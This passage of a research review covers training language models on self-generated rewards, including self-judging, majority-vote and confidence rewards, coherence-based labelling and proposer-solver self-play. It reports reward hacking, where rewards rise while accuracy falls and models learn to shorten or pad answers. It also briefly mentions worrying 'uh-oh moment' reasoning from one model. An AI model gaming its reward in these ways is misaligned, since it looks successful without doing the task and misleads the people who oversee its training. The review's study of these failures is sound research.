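Self-judging produced nearly half the improvement that correct labels did, which is impressive for such a small model. But a majority vote did almost as well without any training, and using the model's judgments to choose an answer did worse than answering once. That last comparison may understate the model's ability to judge, because randomly sampled answers are often less accurate than a model's single most likely answer. Still, it is unclear how much of the gain came from accurate judgments and how much from making the model's usual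 answers more consistent.

The method also improved two newer 3B models by about 15% on school mathematics and 14% on programming problems. When Pang and colleagues trained the 780M model on eight tasks together, its average score on five other tasks rose from 39.3% to 40.9%, and its judgments on unseen tasks became more accurate. These results suggest that self-judging can work, but none of the trained models had more than 3 billion parameters.

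### When models miss their own mistakes

The best evidence on the other side comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison that tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, sudoku and science. Each model judged its own answers and those of related models and other model families. The researchers measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a judge only accepts or rejects, a solver that keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer improves its accuracy by an amount that approaches this gain.

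Invented figures show why they preferred this measure to the accuracy of the verdicts:

| Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 69% | 9 |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 12% | 81% | 98% | 8 |

The judge in the middle row is the most accurate, but it is nearly useless because it accepts almost everything. The judge in the last row rejects many good answers, but it also rejects most of the bad ones.

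Models gained least from judging their own answers. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, though they were often good judges of other families' answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer, so a second check finds few remaining errors. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. This earlier checking would also explain the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gap grew with training computation but tested only older models without reasoning training.

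Four families are too few to confirm the explanation, since they differ in many other ways. Comparing Qwen models before and after reasoning training gives stronger evidence. After the training, the models gained less from judging themselves and accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Part of the drop in gain was probably unavoidable, because a more accurate model has less room to improve and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

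More reasoning effort doesn't reliably make the verdicts better. In Davidson and colleagues' tests on factual questions, it barely changed the overall accuracy of verdicts from GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3. With more effort, OpenAI's models accepted more statements, both right and wrong.

A model might have private information about its own answers, such as how unsure it was when writing them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam answers were correct, both their own and each other's. Qwen predicted which of Llama's answers were correct better than Llama did. Any useful private information Llama had wasn't enough to make up for being the weaker judge.

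Correcting an answer is harder than judging it, because the model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. When Pang and colleagues' 780M model criticized and rewrote its answers, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 25.5%. Critics of self-improvement often asked models for written feedback and a revision in their experiments, and Pang and colleagues reply that their own method needs only a "Yes" or "No". This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover Lu and colleagues' results, which also came from simple verdicts.

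Stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes work by Li, also from 2026, in which weaker models fixed their own errors without outside feedback at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors. The stronger models may still have been more accurate overall.

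### Separating self-preference from quality

A model that rates its own answers above another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate the two, researchers need answers of known quality. They can take wrong answers from two models, A and B, and have each model judge both sets:

| Judge | A's wrong answers accepted | B's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
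| B | 50% | 50% |

In this invented example, A accepts its own wrong answers 20 points more often than B's, but A's mistakes may be harder to spot. If both judges favour their own answers equally, half of the difference comes from self-preference and half from the difficulty of A's mistakes, because the two effects add for judge A and cancel for judge B. For essays, which have no known answers, blind human ratings of the same pairs can provide a baseline. If a judge picks its own essay 70% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, only the extra 10 points need explaining.

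Lu and colleagues also used known answers to measure how often twelve models accepted each other's mistakes, and compared this with how similar the models' solutions were. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers, and produced smaller gains, when their own solutions were more similar to the ones they were judging. The accepted answers were known to be wrong, so the judges weren't rewarding real quality. But the test can't show whether judges favor familiar reasoning or have the same gaps in knowledge as the models they judge, since two models that have learned the same false fact will write similar solutions and accept each other's mistakes.

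Models don't seem to need to recognize their own work for this to happen. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say whether they had written a text. Their accuracy averaged 82.1% for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for 500 words, below the 90% they could have scored by always answering "no".

In a self-rewarding procedure, the model writes both of the answers it compares, so a uniform bias towards its own work would cancel out. But a bias towards its most typical work would push training towards whatever the model already tends to write, including its habitual mistakes.

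### Length and order

A judge's $q$ can hide a preference for long answers. Suppose the judge picks the right answer 85% of the time when it is longer than the wrong one and 55% of the time when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, $q$ is 0.70, but each round of training will also make answers longer. Measuring $q$ separately for the two cases reveals the bias. For subjective tasks, a researcher can pad an answer with repetition and see whether its score rises.

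When Zhou and colleagues ran the original procedure on the stronger Mistral model, the ordinary win rate kept rising as answers grew longer, but the length-controlled rate rose only in the first round and then fell. They also used their own method on the weaker model, repeating the last round of training from the same starting model with and without a penalty on the length of the preferred answers. Answers averaged 2,083 characters without the penalty, 7% more than the 1,941 with it. The length-controlled win rate was 23.4% without the penalty and 24.9% with it, but the ordinary rate was almost the same, at 23.7% and 23.9%. These are single runs, so the 1.5-point difference may be partly chance.

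Order bias affects only judges that see two answers together, not those that score each answer separately. To measure it, researchers show every pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the answer shown first. An unbiased judge does so half the time. In Song and colleagues' tournaments, judges picked the first answer 56% of the time on average across models and rounds, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem.

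An average bias of that size does little harm if the order is random. A judge with $q = 0.70$ would pick the right answer 76% of the time when it came first and 64% when it came second. But the spread suggests that some models or rounds were much more biased. Inconsistent verdicts can be found and discarded by judging each pair in both orders, which takes twice the compute.

### A test to run before training

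A developer who wants a model to judge its own answers needs to know how well it separates its own good answers from its own bad ones. Published accuracy figures for judges rarely measure this, because they usually come from tests on answers written by people or other models. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their judge on answers that people had written.

The test uses a few hundred prompts that resemble those planned for training but must be kept out of the training data. Each prompt has a known answer or careful human comparisons. The model answers each prompt twice with the same sampling settings as in training, and the labels identify the pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The model then judges those pairs with the same judging prompt, scoring scale and averaging that training will use. If training discards ties, the test should discard them too and report how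 many there were.

When there are no ties, the expected gain from selection is the share of mixed pairs multiplied by $q - 0.5$. If 30% of pairs are mixed and $q$ is 0.55, the gain is only 1.5 points, which may not justify the training. Checking how often the longer answer is right is also useful, because the judge's verdicts add nothing useful if always choosing the longer answer does as well.

The number of mixed pairs determines how precise the result is. If the judge picks the right answer in 60% of 50 mixed pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the judge could be guessing. With 200 mixed pairs, the interval is about 53% to 67%. Collecting 200 takes about 670 prompts if 30% of the pairs are mixed.

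After each round of training, the updated model should answer the same prompts again and judge its new answers, because the old pairs may contain mistakes it no longer makes. The share of mixed pairs and $q$ should be recorded separately, since a fall in either can reduce the gain. With 200 mixed pairs per round, a fall in $q$ from 0.70 to 0.60 would be about twice its standard error, so smaller changes between rounds could easily be due to chance.

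## Rewarding agreement or confidence instead of a verdict

A model that is poor at checking its answers may still give right answers more often than wrong ones, or give the right ones more confidently. Several training methods from 2025 rely on this instead of asking the model for a verdict. They reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem, or for how confidently the model wrote it. Early results were good, but longer training usually made the models worse.

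### One set of answers, four rewards

Zuo and colleagues introduced TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) in 2025. Its majority-vote reward is 1 for rollouts that reach the most common final answer and 0 for the rest. This works only if a program can extract and compare the final answers, as it can with numbers.

Confidence rewards use probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step $t$ it gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$. For a rollout of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, three such rewards are

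$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely. The low-entropy reward is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. Sequence probability is the model's chance of writing exactly a given rollout.

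In the invented example below, the vocabulary has four tokens. The model gives them the same four probabilities at every step of a rollout and always picks the most likely one.

| Rollout | Tokens | Probabilities at each step | Final answer | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.49 |
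| B | 30 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 9 | 0 | 2.08 | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| C | 10 | 0.6, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001 | 12 | 0 | 2.43 | −0.69 | 0.006 |
| D | 10 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.03 |

Sequence probability is highest for A because it is short. The model was just as confident at every step of D, but each extra token multiplies the score by another 0.7. Entropy is lowest for B, where the model was nearly sure of every token, as it might be when repeating itself. Self-certainty is highest for C, where the model hesitated between two tokens but almost ruled out the others. None of these rewards depends on the right answer, so the table doesn't give it.

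### Early gains on mathematics problems

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the low-entropy reward in a method called RENT. They also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several other rewards, including their own implementation of TTRL's majority vote. The format reward pays only for presenting the answer in the required form, and the random reward pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Accuracy is in per cent:

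| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

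All three self-generated rewards beat the format and random rewards on average, so the model learned more than how to present its answers. But the format reward alone produced about a third of RENT's gain. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, where the gap is about three problems.

Except on GSM8K, the researchers trained the models on the test problems, without the answers. This is legitimate for a method meant to adapt a model to the problems it is given, but it doesn't show that the model got better at other problems. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, RENT beat the format reward by 9.9 points with Mistral-7B. With the other five models, it was never more than one point ahead, and with three of them it was slightly behind.

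Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, especially those of the final answer, and hardly at all in the early ones.

### Why the favourite answer takes over

He and colleagues explain what these rewards do by applying the KL-penalized objective to majority voting. They take the current model $\pi_k$ as the reference policy in each round. As with DPO, the best next policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, so the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for the majority answer and 1 for everything else. If $p_k$ is the current probability of the majority answer, a fully optimized step gives

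$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

In other words, each step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time:

| | Start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
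| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts out nearly as common as the wrong one, but it loses probability at the same rate as every other minority answer. With the first two starting figures swapped, the model is right 93% of the time after three steps. This process, called sharpening, helps only if the model's most common answer was right to begin with.

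He et al. prove that, under two assumptions, the majority answer's probability approaches 1, so the model ends up always giving the answer it initially gave most often. The solutions that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities, so in this idealized process the model doesn't learn to prefer better arguments for its answer.

One assumption is that the same answer wins the vote in every round, which is doubtful when the vote is close and there are few rollouts. With the probabilities above and eight rollouts, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time and tie about 16% of the time. With 1,024 rollouts, it would win only about 3% of the time. The researchers checked the assumption with 1,024 rollouts on each of four problems, and the majority answer never changed. Its share of the vote rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within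 50 steps. Their main experiments used eight rollouts, so either answer could have won the early rounds on close problems.

The other assumption is that every update makes progress. The theorem requires only that the majority answer's probability keep rising, but the increases could get smaller and smaller, so that the probability levels off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the fully optimized policy. If that fraction is 10% and $\beta = 1$, the combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by about 6% per update, compared with 63% for fully optimized steps.

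The result also depends on updating the reference policy as the model trains. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64, because the penalty would balance the reward there.

For the other rewards, the paper only sketches a proof, and the sketch doesn't cover self-certainty. The argument holds only if more probable answers earn higher rewards, which self-certainty doesn't guarantee. In the invented example, rollout C had the lowest sequence probability but the highest self-certainty.

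### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues then tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model trained only to continue text. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the majority answer in one run and the correct answer in another. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns more reward without getting better at the task.

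Other settings mainly changed how soon the model collapsed. With 32 rollouts per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for one full pass through the problems. The researchers think more rollouts strengthen the majority signal. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which makes training worse on any problem where that answer is wrong.

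Making many small updates from one batch of rollouts was even more harmful. By the later updates the model had changed, but the answers and rewards still came from the older version. In the most extreme case, the model collapsed within 20 steps.

A KL penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps, but the penalty was weak. At the $\beta = 0.005$ used, the formula shows that a fully optimized step would multiply the majority answer's odds by $e^{200}$. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about much stronger penalties, which would also slow useful learning.

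Even when the researchers combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems. They conclude that the decline is a fundamental limit of such rewards, not an engineering problem. They cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025), which used the same majority-vote reward and also examined reward hacking.

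These results don't show that collapse is inevitable. In most settings, training on self-certainty neither caused collapse nor improved the model much. With majority voting, a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training. Either method might have led to collapse with longer training.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

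When He and colleagues used sequence probability as the confidence reward, the model learned to write very short answers, like the invented rollout A. When they used low entropy, it filled its answers with repeated text, like rollout B. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so a model can't increase its reward by shortening or padding its reasoning.

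They suggest that averaging over tokens would probably remove the preference for short answers, but it might cause repetition instead. Another reward they tested, the average log-probability of the tokens, ranks answers exactly as such an average would, and it led to repetition.

They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using that average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

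Training on one problem can also help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Two other problems then went from wrong to right. However, these were the same two that had become right when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers already knew that sharpening helped there. The result therefore doesn't show how often sharpening would help on problems chosen at random.

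### Small datasets and test-time training

The collapse also depended on how many different problems the model trained on. In 600-step runs with majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. With 32 problems, the model quickly reached near-total agreement and then had little left to learn from the reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model was also only about half what it was with 512 problems.

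Dataset size largely reconciles the collapse with the good results for RENT and TTRL. Many of those gains came from datasets in the safe range, since AIME has 30 problems and the AMC set has 83. When He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy similarly rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then levelled off.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet accuracy on two other tests had improved. The model can't have learned this improvement from correct answers, because it had almost none. Better formatting is a plausible explanation, and an earlier study that the paper cites attributes the first gains from such rewards to learning the output format. But He and colleagues didn't compare this run with one that used a format reward, so they can't say how much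 of the gain came from better reasoning. Their own explanation, that small datasets change the model only locally, is also a hypothesis.

### Using the collapse as a test

He and colleagues used this failure as a way to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their measure, the *Model Collapse Step*, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that true labels would have given. The match rate falls that low only when nearly every rollout either gives the same wrong answer and is rewarded, or gives the right answer and is not. In the example where 40% of rollouts share a wrong answer, the reward would still be correct for the 25% that give other wrong answers, since they earn nothing with true labels either.

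Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with true labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than comparing its pass@256 with its pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse, and the whole test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

The test is promising, but He and colleagues describe it as needing no true labels, which is true only of the training. Finding the collapse step does require them, because the measure compares each reward with the true answer, unless a developer uses some substitute for it. The sample is also only seven models, of which three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 110. A difference between model families could therefore produce much of the correlation.

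### A proof that the model becomes confident

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* draws a much more optimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. Its reward is an answer's log-probability, $r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, so its theorems don't cover the written scores that Yuan and colleagues used.

With this reward and $\beta = 1$, an ideal update squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first answer's probability rises to 0.46 after one update and 0.58 after two, whether or not the answer is right.

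Let $F$ be the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, still gives its likeliest answer with a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The main theorem shows that, with high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$F \;\lesssim\; \frac{c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\, n^{1/2}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer, so it is large when those probabilities are low. $c$ is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has for any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero and that the family of models in use contains the ideal next policy.

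The paper calls the model's most likely answer the "optimal" response, but the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident, not that it is correct. On the problem where the wrong answer starts at 40%, the theorem guarantees that the model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, which He et al. would call a failure.

The paper also claims that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, because the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with $T$. But $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the term that remains, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A separate theorem shows that a single update can fail badly when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with $n$, which is a limitation for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability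 of about 0.00003, so $\kappa_0$ is roughly 38,000.

### Labels that predict one another

A majority vote compares answers to one problem, but answers to different problems can also support one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results from using this support. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others.

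Under a single idea of harmlessness, it makes sense to label "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code" as false, and their reverses as true. A model that has learned this idea from human text can predict any one of these four labels from the other three.

ICM scores a labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \text{ without example } i\big) - I(D)$$

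where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ after it has read the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds likeliest, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the result.

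The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 models trained on different labels. The reference labels are the correct labels on the first, second and fourth tasks, and preferences from single human annotators on the third.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
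| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels and beat the single annotators. People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the model recovered an ability that human labellers couldn't have taught it. Wen and colleagues wrote that they were initially very sceptical of these findings, so they removed the true labels from the files and reran the method. One of them also replicated the findings with different code.

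They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and trained a reward model on those labels. An assistant trained with that reward model matched one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. But another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so this comparison is less independent than the tests with known answers.

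ICM does use some outside information. People write the question that each label answers and the rule for contradictions, for example that A and B can't each be better than the other. This rule matters a great deal for some tasks. Without it, the search on the replies task nearly always ended up giving every example the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict from one another.

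The method also fails if the model doesn't already associate the task with the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun.

### What coherence can guarantee

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the pretrained model. The model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. ICM's score is a close variant in which the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

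They illustrate the idea with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else on chips. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose both. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, which a majority vote on each question separately would miss.

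Searching every combination of answers is impossible for more than a few questions, so Qiu and colleagues resample one answer at a time, given the current answers to all the other questions. In theory, repeating this long enough samples each complete set of answers in proportion to a power of its joint probability, and a higher power concentrates the samples on the most coherent sets. In their experiments, raising the power too fast made the process settle on a narrow set of answers too early. They used moderate settings and stopped early, so the method still requires deciding when to stop.

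Their accuracy guarantee applies to *semi-supervised* learning, in which some examples have true labels. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to describe all the right answers under the pretrained model, which is low if those answers are coherent. With $N$ labelled examples, choosing the answers that best balance accuracy on the labels against coherence gives, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

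If $L$ is 100 bits and $\delta$ is 0.05, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, 1,000 guarantee only 36%, and 400 guarantee nothing. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best lower bound comes from the starting distribution closest to the one that generated the data, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest available.

That is a better reason for optimism than a proof that confidence grows, because it concerns accuracy. It also fits Wen and colleagues' results, including the failure with the poems, where the intended answers weren't coherent under the model. But a pretrained model approximates what people write, so a popular and internally consistent set of false beliefs could be more coherent than the truth. The theory also assumes that the order of examples makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.

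The guarantee also needs labels, which the methods it is meant to explain don't use. For training without any labels, Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when optimizing coherence would achieve the same goal.

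## Letting the model write its own training problems

Majority-vote and confidence rewards remove the need for known answers, but people still have to supply the problems. A model can write those too, which saves money and lets the problems get harder as the model improves. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem, and another, the solver, tries to answer it. The training method then has to decide which answers are right and reward the proposer for writing problems that are worth solving.

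### The proposer and solver loop

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) uses a single network for both roles and switches between them with different prompts. As proposer, the network receives a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. It then writes a short Python program and an input. The interpreter runs the program, and if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output twice, the loop stores it with its input and output.

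Each problem hides the program, the input or the output, and the solver has to supply the missing part. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The solver may have to work out the output, find an input that gives 7, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. When the solver has to find an input, the interpreter checks the answer by running the program on it, because several inputs might give the same output. When the solver has to write a program, it sees only half of the pairs and a short description. The other pairs are used to test whether the program follows a general rule or just lists the cases the solver saw.

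Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the loop would have started without it.

### Why middling problems earn the most

Most of these systems train the solver by sampling several answers to a problem and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and four out of eight are right, each right answer scores 0.5 above average and each wrong one 0.5 below, so training favors the right answers. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the problem. With a pass rate of $p$, the average squared difference from the group's average is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.11 when $p$ is 1/8, and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

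A proposer that earned nothing for difficulty could fill the training data with problems that the solver always gets right. If it earned more whenever the solver failed, it could write impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the solver's pass rate $p$ to set the proposer's reward:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

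Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different rule, in which $\hat{p}$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Pass rate, or share agreeing in R-Zero | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

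The two rules give the same reward when the solver always or never succeeds, but they differ in between. Zhao and colleagues' rule gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem that the solver answers correctly one time in ten, perhaps by a lucky guess, gets a reward of 0.9.

R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If five answers out of ten are the same wrong number, the proposer earns the full reward. It could also do so with an ambiguous question if the solver's answers split evenly between two readings.

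### What decides whether an answer is right

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turns. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it uses the solver's majority answer as the label. While the solver stays fixed, the proposer learns to write questions on which about half of the solver's answers match the majority, and it loses some reward for writing many similar questions in one batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver next trains on the questions for which three to seven of its answers match the majority.

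*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write requests and answer them. The main reward comes from Skywork, a separate reward model, though people sometimes describe the system as learning from its own quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model adds a score from 0 to 7.

| System | What decides success | Base model | Main result | Reported problem |
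|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | average on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4% | worrying reasoning when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B |
| R-Zero | majority of the solver's answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% | scores fell after the third round |
| Language Self-Play | separate reward model, plus the model's own score | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | won 40.6% of comparisons with the base model | some runs degenerated into nonsense |

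A fourth approach goes back to games. *SPIRAL: Self-Play on Zero-Sum Games Incentivizes Reasoning* (2025) trains a language model by having it play multi-turn text games against a copy of itself. Nobody has to write problems, because each move by one copy gives the other a new position. The rules determine the winner as reliably as they do in checkers, but winning only measures skill at the game. Whether playing also improves the model's reasoning has to be tested separately.

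#### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero's best 7B model scored 1.8 points higher on average than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. The Absolute Zero model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

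Some of the gain made without human-written problems probably came from teaching an untuned model to use abilities it already had. Qwen's own instruction tuning raised the 7B base model's average from 39.8% to 46.7%. Results also depended on the starting model. The 3B, 7B and 14B coding models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made mathematics problems.

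The Llama model also occasionally wrote what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment", a chain of reasoning that raised safety concerns. The interpreter checks only the answers, so it does not discourage such reasoning when the answer is right.

#### R-Zero

R-Zero treats the solver's majority vote as the correct answer, and these labels became less accurate as the proposer's questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions after each round, using GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The majority label was right for 79% of questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third. The proposer keeps looking for questions on which the solver is divided, and the majority vote is less reliable on those questions.

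All three model sizes in a longer experiment eventually declined:

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Larger models peaked later, but three models aren't enough to establish a rule. All three kept some of their gains, so this failure was much milder than the collapses described earlier. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a similar system for models that answer questions about images, average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to decline within four.

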